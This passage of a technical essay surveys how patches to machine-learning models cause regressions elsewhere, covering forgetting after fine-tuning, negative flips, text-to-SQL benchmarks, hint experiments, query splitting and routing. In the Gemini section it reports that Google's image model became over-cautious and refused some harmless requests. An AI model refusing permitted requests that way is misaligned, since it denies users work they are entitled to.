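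| Background | Object | Margin before | Margin after patching the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Helpful | Misleading | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Misleading | Helpful | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Misleading | Misleading | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The patch repairs the third group but breaks the second, whose images the model had classified correctly only because the helpful background outweighed the misleading object. Alavi proves that worst-slice accuracy in this model never falls as patches cover more spurious features, so a developer who tracked only that measure would miss the damage to the second group. In simulations, 98.4% of the losses the theory predicted occurred when the spurious feature was randomised in every training example, but only 35% occurred when it was randomised in half of them. Deep networks trained on images showed the same pattern of gains and losses.

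Repairing how a model combines steps can also make it worse at the individual steps. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies small learned add-ons for a language model, each of which performs one operation, such as shifting the digits of a number. Training an add-on to work with another could make it worse at its own operation. Adding examples of the original operation to the training data reduced this decline. A developer who trains on three-table queries should likewise mix in some simple ones.

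### How much language models forget

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, lowered scores for general abilities by an average of 33.2 points. Before fine-tuning on nutrition, Qwen3-8B acknowledged 99.6% of the queries that weren't about food. Afterward, it acknowledged 10.7%. Another fine-tuned model solved 65.0% of mathematics problems, up from 40.6%, but stopped following instructions such as writing only in lower case.

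The damage also varies by skill and by model. *CapTrack* (2026) examines models after further training on legal material. Their understanding of a supplied text barely declined, but robustness across languages fell by up to 29.4% for Llama models. Coverage of what the user needed also fell, by 14.1% for Llama and 18.5% for Gemma, but only 0.9% for Qwen. A regression set of English reading-comprehension questions would have missed most of these losses.

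How much a patch breaks also depends on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers. Before training, a judge preferred Llama 3.1 8B's answers to GPT-4's in 41.6% of conversations. That share fell to zero after supervised training on an arithmetic game, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same game. Supervised training on answers that the model generated afresh at the start of each pass through the data also reduced forgetting substantially, and took less computation than full reinforcement learning.

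### Does divergence from the old model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose predicting these losses from the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task. This needs no data from old tasks.

They first tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In language models, divergence explained 71%.

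The theory also gives a reason why reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised training. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1, and only B and C are correct. If reinforcement learning keeps only the model's own correct answers, the probabilities become 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. This is the closest the model can stay to its old behaviour without ever being wrong, with a divergence of 0.92 nats. Supervised training on examples that use only C pushes the divergence towards 2.30 nats. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on supervised examples chosen to minimise divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

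Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Reinforcement learning produced the smallest divergences and the least forgetting. But when they compared supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers with supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers, the model that had diverged more forgot less in four of the six comparisons.

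*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) adds to the doubt, because more divergence correlated with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on another. However, each correlation used only six models, so it would have to exceed 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level.

Researchers may disagree partly because they measure divergence on different data. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that divergence on the old task's inputs sets an upper limit on how much performance on that task can fall. Limiting divergence on the new data prevents forgetting only when the new data are close enough to the old. A developer with a regression set can measure divergence directly on it, even for inputs with no recorded answers. This takes little effort and helps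 find inputs worth reading, but a large divergence may only mean that the model now words its answers differently. On present evidence, measuring divergence can't replace counting negative flips.

### Losses that are not forgetting

A score can also fall even though the model still has the ability being tested, as happened with the stopping fault on BBH. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned versions they checked did worse on common-sense questions, with a deficit of 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again and required only a letter as the answer, the deficit became a gain of 1.7 points.

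Many of the apparent losses came from answers that omitted the requested final line. One released model scored 83.3% on mathematics, and the original scored 92.9%. Counting only answers that included the line, they scored 95.8% and 96.0% respectively. The second comparison overstates the new model's relative performance if that model tends to omit the line on harder questions, but it suggests that the missing line explains much of the gap.

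Such a loss still matters to anyone whose software reads that final line. A regression test should therefore use the format that users need.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction inside models. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that left out some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules in their output but could still interpret text that used them. They lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

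The time until a behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the time until the underlying representation decayed was proportional to 1/η². A learning rate ten times smaller would therefore make the behaviour last ten times as long and the representation a hundred times as long. Slower training may leave more of the old ability intact for a later repair, although it won't stop the behaviour from changing.

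Random variation in training can also look like forgetting. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. A developer can test a patched model directly to see whether it is safe to release, but has to repeat the training several times to claim that the training method does no harm. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two methods would take about 11 runs of each.

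### Sending risky inputs back to the old model

If a developer could predict negative flips, the system could send those inputs to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested this idea in August 2026 on updates to open language models, such as Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, using six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming.

Across five updates within the same model family, negative flip rates ranged from 2.6% to 55.2%. The highest rate came from a Mistral update that raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 1.8 points but broke 248 of the old model's 449 correct answers. These were full version updates, so a small patch should usually break less. Some of the flips were on questions the old model had answered correctly by chance. On GPQA, a difficult multiple-choice test, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a new random guess would be wrong three times out of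 four.

Sheng and Lu then looked for signals that could identify flips. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of how differently the two versions scored the same answer helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best for every task and update, and combining several rarely helped.

Most of these tests considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly, which can't be identified in deployment. On one multiple-choice benchmark, confidence had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.85 on those questions, but between 0.59 and 0.63 on all questions, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

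In a small trial, the riskiest 10% of inputs went to the old model. Sending a random 10% would catch about a tenth of the flips.

| Update and benchmark | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught by comparing versions | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to 2.5, mathematics (GSM8K) | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, code (MBPP) | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
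| Gemma 1.1 to 2, code (HumanEval) | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

Catching flips didn't always raise accuracy, because the system also went back to the old model on questions that only the new one could answer. The only clear gain was about three of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the researchers chose the signals after seeing the results. Comparing versions also requires running both models. As with any gate, an exact rule is safer where one exists, such as using the old model for every query that mentions a date.

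Another option is to discourage flips during training. Ricci and colleagues did this for image classifiers that gain new classes, which tend to crowd the old ones. Their method gives the new classes a bonus during training and removes it afterward, so the model must learn to recognise the old classes by a wider margin. The model also learns from the correct predictions of the old model and of a separately trained new one. On ImageNet, one version lowered the negative flip rate from 9.15% to 6.09% of test images and barely changed the overall error rate. A second version lowered the flip rate to 6.02% but raised the overall error rate by 1.2 points.

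### Gemini's images of people

A fix can also do harm when it affects inputs that didn't need it. In February 2024, Google added image generation to its Gemini app. About three weeks later, it stopped the app from making pictures of people, after users who asked for historical subjects, such as German soldiers in 1943, received racially diverse groups.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure on the company's blog that month. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for a picture of football players may not want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a person's race or a historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

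Google's account doesn't include enough technical detail to show which component caused each error, but it does suggest what a regression set for such a patch should contain. Requests for unspecified people would test the repair itself, but the patch could have done very well on these and still failed on others. Requests for a specific group or a historical scene would test whether the patch affected requests it shouldn't have. Harmless requests that mention ethnicity would show whether refusals had increased.

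### When a loss elsewhere is acceptable

The patch in the database example produced 270 repairs and 265 negative flips. If every answer matters equally, the patch is better than no patch by only five answers. But if a negative flip does even 2% more harm than a repair does good, the patch is worse. This extra harm is plausible, because people may have stopped checking answers that used to be reliable. On the other hand, if a correct complex answer is worth three simple ones, the net gain of 100 complex answers easily outweighs the loss of 95 simple ones. The people affected by the errors should help set these values.

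The performance gap is a poor guide to this decision. The patch narrows the gap between simple and complex queries from 40 points to 19, almost entirely by raising accuracy on the complex ones. A patch that lowered accuracy on simple queries to 69% and left complex ones at 50% would produce the same gap and help nobody. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. A smaller gap should therefore not count as evidence of success without a check that accuracy on the weaker slice improved.

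CAMEL did worse on the large Waterbirds slices but better on the rare ones, so the objection has less force here. The developer still has to show that the loss was necessary. There is no reason to accept it if another patch gives the same gain with a smaller loss, or if the system can keep using the old model on the large slices.

Lower accuracy on the stronger slice is sometimes the right result. If the chest X-ray model learns to ignore drains, its score on patients who already have one may fall, but the accuracy it loses came from detecting the drain, which had little medical value. Similarly, if a model wrongly favours one group of applicants for a fixed number of places, correcting those errors removes an advantage that came at other applicants' expense.

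### A release rule

A developer who sees the results first can always find a reason why a particular loss is acceptable. The rule should therefore come before the training:

1. Choose the gain that the target slice needs and the largest loss that each protected slice may suffer. Set separate limits on negative flips where a broken answer would be especially harmful.
2. Set aside a fresh test set that nobody uses to find the weak slice, generate training data or choose settings. Alavi's method for certifying a repaired model has the same requirement.
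3. Release the patch only if the confidence interval for the gain lies above the required minimum and the interval for each loss lies below its limit.
4. Repeat the test after any retraining, even if only the random seed has changed.

On all 9,500 simple queries, the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.6 to 1.4 points. The patch passes if the limit is 2 points but fails if it is 1 point, so the limit has to be set before the loss is measured. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos used reinforcement learning to repair their Greek model, they registered their targets in advance. They met two of them and reported that a third result had improved by 9.1 points but missed its target.

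A patch has to pass on every protected slice, so testing more slices makes it more likely that a good patch will be rejected. It doesn't increase the chance of releasing a patch that exceeds a limit. If a harmless patch has a 90% chance of passing on each of 20 slices, and the results are independent, it passes on all of them only 12% of the time. A few protected slices with large test sets work better than many with small ones.

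After release, the developer should keep the old model available and run both versions on a sample of real queries. People can then judge the answers that differ and check that any software that reads those answers still works. The developer should also track what share of queries are complex. This patch gains 20 points on complex queries and loses 1 point on simple ones, so it raises average accuracy only while complex queries make up more than 4.8% of the traffic, and they made up just 5% in the test.

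## Complex database questions, a worked case

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into an SQL query that a database can run. The model gets the question and the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns. The task suits the study of complex queries because a program can run the model's query and compare the rows it returns with those from a reference query. Researchers can also grade a question's difficulty by the steps needed to answer it.

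The comparison isn't foolproof. Spider 2.0, a benchmark built on business databases, began with one reference query per task. According to *Spider 2.0-AIFunc* (2026), the benchmark's maintainers later found that many tasks have several valid queries that return different correct results. A reference query can also be wrong. In *NL2SQLBench*, Hou, Pei and colleagues (2026) tested ten text-to-SQL systems on the BIRD benchmark, and all ten failed on the same 278 of the 1,534 questions. People who reviewed those 278 questions found incorrect reference queries for a considerable share of them.

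### One simple question and one complex one

*Text2GraphQuery-Bench* (Lyu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple question about the opening dates of all credit accounts. The query has to find the accounts, keep those of type "credit" and return one column.

A complex one comes from Varadharajan, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas*. They built a benchmark on the database of DevRev, a company whose software organises work around support tickets and product issues. The question asks which ten product enhancements attracted the most tickets per sales partner, counting only teams whose ticket numbers had risen by at least 25% in a quarter. The query has to:

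1. Count each team's tickets in the first and second quarters of 2025, and keep the teams with a large enough rise.
2. Find the enhancements linked to those teams' second-quarter tickets.
3. Count the tickets for each enhancement, and divide by the number of active partners selling to the customers concerned.
4. Keep the ten highest.
5. Look up the theme and description of each, and calculate two ticket rates for every linked customer.
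6. Sort the enhancements, then the customers within each one.

If a model had a 95% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, it would get all six right only 74% of the time. A mistake in the first step changes every later number, yet the final table still looks plausible.

The second step also depends on how the database stores links. Each ticket has a list of linked items, which may be issues, enhancements or other tickets, so the query has to unpack the list and keep only the items of the right type. A model can't infer this structure from the column's name alone.

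### Accuracy on easy and extra-hard graph queries

Lyu and colleagues measured how question difficulty affects models' ability to query graph databases, which store items and the named connections between them. The models wrote queries in GQL, a new international standard language for such databases. Easy questions involve a single item or connection, while extra-hard ones need a path of three or more connections, several matching steps or nested totals.

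| Model | Easy | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no examples | 64.8% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, no examples | 37.3% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | about 63% | 31.5% |

Extra-hard questions make up less than 5% of the benchmark. The models answered without extended reasoning, and developers have since released stronger ones, so these figures don't show the best that current AI can do.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.5's overall accuracy from 46.2% to 54.9%. The examples were the same for every question, so they mostly taught the model the query language, and the share of its queries with valid grammar rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. Even with the examples, Claude Opus 4.8 got only 43.8% of the extra-hard questions right.

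Fine-tuning helped the small Qwen model much more, raising its overall accuracy from 16.0% to 45.1%. Lyu and colleagues point out that its relative drop in accuracy from easy to extra hard questions shrank from 86.9% to 50.3%. But the gap stayed at about 32 percentage points, because accuracy rose by roughly the same amount on both. The training taught the model GQL, which every question needs, and did little specifically for the difficult steps.

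Fine-tuning changed which errors were most common. Before it, 35.6% of GQL errors were syntax errors and 45.2% came from choosing the wrong part of the schema. Afterwards, 6.0% of the remaining errors were syntax errors and 51.0% were faulty totals and averages. For example, models tried to average a count in one step, which GQL forbids.

Some of the schema errors may be faults in the benchmark. In one published example, the question was how many accounts have received funds. The model's query used the connection "ReceivesTo" and was scored as wrong because the reference query used "FundsFrom". "ReceivesTo" appears to fit the question better.

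### DevRev's difficulty score

Text-to-SQL systems have improved quickly on public tests. *ReFoRCE* (2025) introduced a system that refines its own queries and chooses among several by vote. It scored 31.26% on the part of Spider 2.0 that uses the Snowflake database system. By May 2026, the best entry on that leaderboard had reached 96.70%, and a version of ReFoRCE with a newer model had scored 62.89%. But on DevRev's 900 questions, ReFoRCE got only 29.1% right.

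Varadharajan and colleagues use a language model to grade these questions from 0 to 5 on each of seven parts, for a maximum of 35.

| Part | What raises the score | In the question about enhancements |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Several conditions decide what counts | Teams with a rise of at least 25% |
| Derived metric | The query must calculate a value | Tickets per active partner |
| Population | Filters narrow the data | Only tickets from qualifying teams |
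| Multi-stage logic | One result feeds the next step | Pick ten enhancements, then analyse them |
| Output | The user names many fields | Theme, description and two rates |
| Time | The question needs exact periods | Two quarters of 2025 |
| SQL constructs | The query needs many SQL features | Unpacking lists, ranking, intermediate tables |

The scoring model's only input is the text of the question, so a system could calculate the score before it answers and use it to decide how to handle the question. It can't use the number of tables in the correct query this way, because it doesn't have that query yet.

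Varadharajan and colleagues compared their own system with APEX-SQL (2026), FlexSQL and ReFoRCE, all using GPT-5.2. APEX-SQL forms hypotheses about the schema and tests them on the database, while FlexSQL drafts four plans for each question. The first three columns of figures are average marks from a language-model judge, as a percentage of the maximum. The last is the share of all answers that the judge accepted as correct.

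| System | Easy (139 questions) | Medium (250) | Hard (511) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevRev's system | 80.1 | 80.9 | 78.1 | 91.7% |
| FlexSQL | 55.1 | 48.9 | 42.8 | 37.1% |
| APEX-SQL | 56.5 | 53.7 | 41.4 | 27.2% |
| ReFoRCE | 48.5 | 36.2 | 27.2 | 29.1% |

The three other systems do worse as the questions get harder, but difficulty explains only part of their failures. The paper's figures imply that FlexSQL correctly answered 44.6% of the easy questions, 39.6% of the medium ones and 33.9% of the hard ones. It failed more than half of the easy questions, so a patch for hard questions alone would leave many of its failures unfixed.

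The scoring probably favours DevRev's system. An answer counts as correct only if it passes a series of checks taken from that system, runs on the database and satisfies the judge, which is also GPT-5.2. DevRev's system repairs its queries until they pass these checks. One check rejects any query that uses SQL's approximate text search, even if its result is right. But the checks also correct some mistakes automatically, which may help the other systems.

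The judge receives the question, the query, the schema and the first five rows of the result, but no reference answer. DevRev's system scored 85.8% on 120 Spider 2.0 questions with public reference answers.

### Which component carries the hard questions

To see which parts of the system mattered, Varadharajan and colleagues removed or simplified them one at a time:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
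| Full system | 91.7% |
| No checks before running the query | 85.8% |
| No extra tables fetched after an error | 83.2% |
| Plain error messages instead of classified errors with repair advice | 78.5% |
| Column names and types only | 76.7% |

Removing details of the schema, such as the fields inside each list, the permitted values and some sample data, caused the largest loss. It lowered accuracy by 64.4 points on questions that need many SQL constructs. Only 24 questions have the top score for constructs, so that figure may rest on few examples, but a loss this large is hard to attribute to chance. Much of the difficulty of these questions therefore came from missing information about the data.

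The researchers also built the system up from its simplest version. A model that wrote one query and stopped got 38.2% right. Choosing relevant tables raised this to 46.6%, and adding the classified errors raised it to 86.8%. With plain error messages instead, the system reached 78.5%, which suggests that most of the 40-point gain came from letting the model see its error and try again. Without the step that fetches extra tables, the system scored 86.8% in these results but 83.2% in the other set, so differences of a few points mean little.

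The system correctly answered 22 of the 26 questions with the top score for derived metrics (84.6%), its lowest result on any of the seven parts. But the sample is small, and the 95% Wilson interval, from 66% to 94%, includes its overall accuracy of 91.7%.

### The hint experiment

Varadharajan and colleagues then used the difficulty score to patch the other systems without retraining them. They added hints to the questions a system had failed, targeting the parts with high scores. If a question scored high on multi-stage logic, for example, the hint was to plan the stages before writing any SQL.

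ReFoRCE had failed 638 questions and answered 262 correctly. With hints, it answered 48.1% of the 638, or 307. The paper reports this as a rise from 29.1% to 63.2%:

(262 + 307) / 900 = 63.2%

The sum assumes that all 262 earlier answers would still be correct with hints. Varadharajan and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave hints only for the failed questions. Nobody knows in advance which questions a deployed system will fail, so the system would have to add hints to the other questions too.

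APEX-SQL had 245 correct answers and 655 failures. With hints, it answered 19.5% of the failures, or 128, and the same calculation raises its score from 27.2% to 41.4%. The table shows how both results would change if hints broke some of the earlier correct answers:

| Earlier correct answers that break | ReFoRCE | APEX-SQL |
|---|---|---|
| None, as reported | 63.2% | 41.4% |
| 10% | 60.3% | 38.7% |
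| 50% | 48.7% | 27.8% |
| All | 34.1% | 14.2% |

ReFoRCE would still have a net gain if all 262 of its earlier correct answers became wrong, because it repaired 307 others. APEX-SQL's gain would disappear if 52% of its earlier correct answers became wrong.

### What happens when a repair step sees every query

Hou and colleagues' results show how much this untested assumption can matter. Many text-to-SQL systems have a revision step, in which the model reviews its query and may change it. Hou and colleagues ran this step on correct queries as well as failed ones. The counts below follow from the percentages they report for systems using the model DeepSeek-V3:

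| System and benchmark | Repairs | Negative flips | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS with unit tests, BIRD | 106 | 85 | 62.9% | 64.3% |
| E-SQL, BIRD | 35 | 35 | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| GSR, ScienceBenchmark | 32 | 62 | 40.5% | 30.4% |

GSR's revision step broke 62 of 121 correct queries, a negative flip rate of 51%. If Hou and colleagues had revised only the failures and added the repairs to the old score, GSR would have appeared to improve from 40.5% to 51.2%. E-SQL's revision step would also have looked useful, although it broke as many queries as it repaired.

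Hints given before the system drafts a query may do less damage than revisions to a finished one, but a hint to plan several stages could easily make the system overcomplicate a question that needs only one stage.

### What a second attempt alone might have gained

Another problem with the hint experiment is that ReFoRCE got a second attempt at every question it had failed, and the paper reports no rerun without hints. The 63.2% therefore includes questions solved in either of two attempts, while the 29.1% includes only those solved in a single attempt.

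Suppose ReFoRCE always answers 62 of the 900 questions correctly, has a 50% chance on each of another 400 and always gets the remaining 438 wrong. One run then gives 262 correct answers on average, which matches its actual score. Rerunning only the 638 failures gives about 100 more, so the score appears to rise to 40.2% even though ReFoRCE hasn't changed. Rerunning all 900 would give about 262 again.

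*APEX-SQL*'s results on Spider 2.0 give a rough idea of how large this effect can be. The system's final answer was right for 53.03% of the questions, but at least one of eight candidate queries was right for 68.44%. So about a third of the questions it failed had a correct query among the eight, though a single extra attempt would usually recover fewer.

The gain can also be zero. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) used the older GPT-4o mini at a setting that suppresses random variation. When a query ran but returned the wrong result, the system told the model so and let it try again. This fixed none of the 174 queries that failed this way.

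These studies used other models and databases, so they give only a loose range for how many failures a second attempt alone would fix, from none to about a third. ReFoRCE's 48.1% is above that range, so the hints probably helped it. APEX-SQL's 19.5% is within it, so a second attempt might explain the whole gain. Varadharajan and colleagues also ran APEX-SQL without its usual vote among several answers, which probably made its results vary more between runs.

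The judge's errors add to the uncertainty. If it wrongly accepted 5% of incorrect answers, a rerun of ReFoRCE's 638 failures could produce as many as 32 false repairs, or 3.5 points.

### Did the hints target the right difficulty?

The researchers argue that the difficulty score correctly identified what made the questions hard, because ReFoRCE gained most on ranking questions (39.6 points) and gained a lot on date questions (35.5). But it gained at least 31 points in all six categories they compared, and many questions belong to several categories. APEX-SQL gained less on ranking questions than in any other category, and FlexSQL gained most on statistical ones. If the hints worked by matching the difficulty of each question, the three systems' gains should follow a more similar pattern.

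Varadharajan and colleagues attribute ReFoRCE's larger gain to its trouble with Snowflake's version of SQL. If they are right, part of the patch's effect came from correcting syntax, and a general reminder about Snowflake might have worked as well as a hint chosen by difficulty.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair test would run each system on all 900 questions under four conditions:

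- without hints
- without hints again, to measure how much the answers vary
- with a hint chosen from the question's difficulty scores
- with a hint of similar length taken from a randomly chosen question

The result for the third condition minus the average of the first two gives the effect of adding a matched hint. Comparing the third condition with the fourth shows whether the match matters. Repairs and negative flips should be counted relative to the first run, then compared with the numbers from the unhinted rerun.

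The judge should not be shown which condition produced an answer, and people should check a sample of its verdicts against reference results. If the researchers wrote the hints after reading the failures, they also need to test on new questions. With 900 questions, if the results of two conditions differed on 270 of them, a paired test would detect a five-point difference about 80% of the time.

A smaller test could fill the main gaps in the existing experiment by rerunning ReFoRCE's 638 failures without hints and its 262 correct answers with hints. At the reported $0.27 per question, those 900 runs would cost about $243.

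### Missing information or faulty reasoning

Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini 500 questions about a standard business database with eight tables, to separate errors caused by missing schema information from errors in reasoning. Without the schema, the model got 11 right. Nearly all of its other queries failed to run, mostly because they named tables or columns that didn't exist.

Their system then read the current tables and columns from the database, gave the model the relevant ones and checked the names in its query. Accuracy rose to 96% on simple questions and 95% on medium ones, but only to 40.7% on complex ones. Of the 187 remaining failures, 13 produced an error and 174 ran but returned the wrong result. Mishra and colleagues estimate that 60–70% of the 174 grouped or totalled the data incorrectly, and that the rest joined tables wrongly or applied the wrong filters.

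They classify all 174 as reasoning errors. That is the most likely explanation for most of them, but the model could have used the correct names and still lacked information, such as what a column means, which values it contains or how the company defines revenue. In DevRev's system, such details mattered even when the model had the column names.

Giving the model exactly the right tables and columns is a more direct test. When Hou and colleagues did this on BIRD, the accuracy of the TA-SQL system rose from 59.7% to 69.1%. Choosing the wrong part of the schema therefore accounted for about a quarter of its errors. Reasoning mistakes, ambiguous questions and faulty reference queries could contribute to the rest.

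Missing definitions can reduce accuracy even more. Lyu and colleagues rewrote graph questions in the language of a business analyst, often leaving out exact values. Qwen3.7-Max answered between 3.6% and 9.7% of these correctly, depending on the subject. Adding a sentence or two with the missing definitions raised the range to 19.5–36.4%. Without those definitions, some of the questions may have been impossible to answer. For example, the rewriting instructions include a request for companies incorporated on 23 March 2006 that becomes a request to analyse trends "over 2026".

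A developer can sort the failures that remain after a patch by what the query does:

| Failure | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Names a table or column that doesn't exist | Missing schema | Supply the current schema |
| Unpacks a list wrongly | Missing details of the fields inside it | Add field descriptions and sample values |
| Uses the wrong date or definition of revenue | Missing definition | Ask an expert who sees only the model's input |
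| Returns one total instead of a total per region | Reasoning | Give the steps in words and ask for the query again |
| Uses "and" where the question says "or" | Reasoning | Ask for that condition alone |
| Answers the question but differs from the reference | Faulty reference | Have an expert write a new reference query |

If the model fails on a query even with the right tables, definitions and sample values, the developer can also give it a step-by-step plan. If it then succeeds, that suggests it can write the SQL but can't work out the steps. If it still fails, it probably can't carry out one of the steps, and testing each one separately should show which.

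## Retrieval, routing and multi-step systems

A language-model system often handles a request in several steps, each with its own prompt and sometimes its own model. In a shop's customer-service system, for example, a query rewriter turns "what about the blue one?" into a self-contained request. A planner lists the steps, a tool selector picks an action such as looking up an order, and an answer writer replies to the customer. Some systems also search a collection of documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey of such systems, places query rewriting and splitting before the search.

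A developer can therefore repair a weak slice at several points in the system. If the system fails on complex queries, the developer can split them into simpler ones, send them to a stronger model, or correct one of the system's components.

### Splitting complex search queries

A question about iPhone shipments in 2022 and 2023 requires two facts, which may be in different documents. Splitting the question gives one search for each year. In *When should I search more*, Wen, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined 200 queries from each of three public benchmarks and judged that 48.3% needed splitting. The share in ordinary traffic is probably lower, because two of the benchmarks consist of questions that need several documents.

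One of these two is HotpotQA. Wen and colleagues compared search methods on its easy and hard questions using MAP@10, which is high when the right documents come near the top of the first ten results. If a question has two right documents and they come first and fourth, its score is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%. These are the averages with a search engine that compares embeddings:

| How the model learned to write search queries | Easy questions | Hard questions | Gap |
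|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 33.5% | 11.2 points |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 42.3% | 38.2% | 4.1 points |
| The paper's adaptive method | 50.4% | 41.5% | 8.9 points |

The adaptive method, ACQO, trains a language model with three billion parameters to decide how many searches a question needs:

1. The model reads the question and writes between one and three search queries.
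2. The search engine returns a ranked list of documents for each query.
3. The system merges the lists. If a document has rank r in a list, that list contributes 1/r, and the document's merged score is 1 divided by the sum of these contributions. The lowest score comes first, and the search engine's own scores break ties.
4. During training, reinforcement learning rewards the model when the right documents come near the top.

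A document that ranks second in two lists has a merged score of 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, which ties with a document that ranks first in one list and is missing from the other. Early in training, the reward depends on the best combination of the model's queries, so a useless query doesn't lower it and the model can try different queries. Later, the model trains on harder questions and the reward depends on all its queries together, which discourages unnecessary ones.

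ACQO scored highest on both kinds of question, although its gap was twice that of plain reinforcement learning, so the gap is again a poor guide to which method to use. Another language model, answering HotpotQA questions from the retrieved documents, had an accuracy of 31.6% with ACQO's queries and 16.4% with the original questions.

How much splitting helps depends on the search engine. Without splitting, ACQO's overall MAP@10 fell from 49.4% to 42.3% with embedding search, but only from 51.2% to 49.9% with keyword search. The model trained with keyword search tended to write a single query listing all the important words, while the one trained with embedding search wrote several natural questions. Performance dropped when Wen and colleagues switched a trained model to the other search engine, so changing search engines may require retraining.

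ACQO also writes all its queries before the first search, so it can't use the answer to one search to write the next. It would need to do that to find the birthplace of a film's director, for example, if the director's name were unknown.

### Why splitting every query does harm

Suppose someone wants a light laptop with 16 GB of memory for under $1,500. A search for "16 GB of memory" alone drops the weight and price conditions, so it matches thousands of laptops, most of them too heavy or too expensive. Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?*, call this loss of information semantic dilution. They tested queries with one to ten conditions, where the best document had to meet all of them. The scores below are NDCG@10, which gives more credit to relevant documents ranked near the top and has a maximum of 100.

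| Conditions in the query | Whole query | One search per condition | Groups of two or three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.3 | 75.3 | 84.3 |
| 3 | 86.6 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 64.8 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 43.1 | 28.8 | 42.3 |

Running one search per condition lowered scores on the short queries by 9 to 10.5 points and didn't improve scores on the long ones. Grouping more conditions into each search lowered scores less, partly because queries with two or three conditions were then not split.

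Splitting the query did help at the next stage, reranking, where a slower model rescores the 50 best documents from the first search. On queries with four to ten conditions, checking each document against smaller groups of conditions scored 3.9 to 7.6 points higher than checking it against the whole query. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend searching with the whole query and splitting it only for reranking.

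This task differs from HotpotQA, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. A HotpotQA question has two right documents, and separate searches can find one each, whereas the laptop buyer wants one product that meets every condition. A developer should consider splitting the first search when the facts are likely to be in different documents, and keep it whole when one document must satisfy all the conditions.

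The system also has to recognise which queries are worth splitting. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that splitting an already precise query can add noise, and suggests splitting only when a question probably needs several documents. *AtomicRAG* (2026) uses a simple gate, in which a language model rates each query's complexity from 0 to 10 and the system splits only those that score above a fixed threshold. Like the gates inside a single model, this gate should be tested on simple queries.

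Badly written search queries can also make results worse when the question isn't split. Keyword search on HotpotQA found 88.9% of the right documents in its first ten results when it used the original questions. It found 79.3% when an untrained three-billion-parameter model rewrote the questions without splitting them, and 81.2% when the model also split them. A developer should therefore compare any rewriter's results with those from the user's original words.

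### Routing and the oracle gap

In routing, a program called a router sends each query to one of several models. It might send most queries to a cheap model and hard ones to a stronger, more expensive model.

Researchers compare routers with an oracle, a hypothetical router that picks a model that answers correctly whenever there is one. The oracle's accuracy is the share of queries that at least one model gets right, and the oracle gap is that accuracy minus the router's. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that on LLMRouterBench, a comparison of 33 models on 21 datasets, the best single model averaged 68.0% accuracy, the best router 71.9% and the oracle 91.6%.

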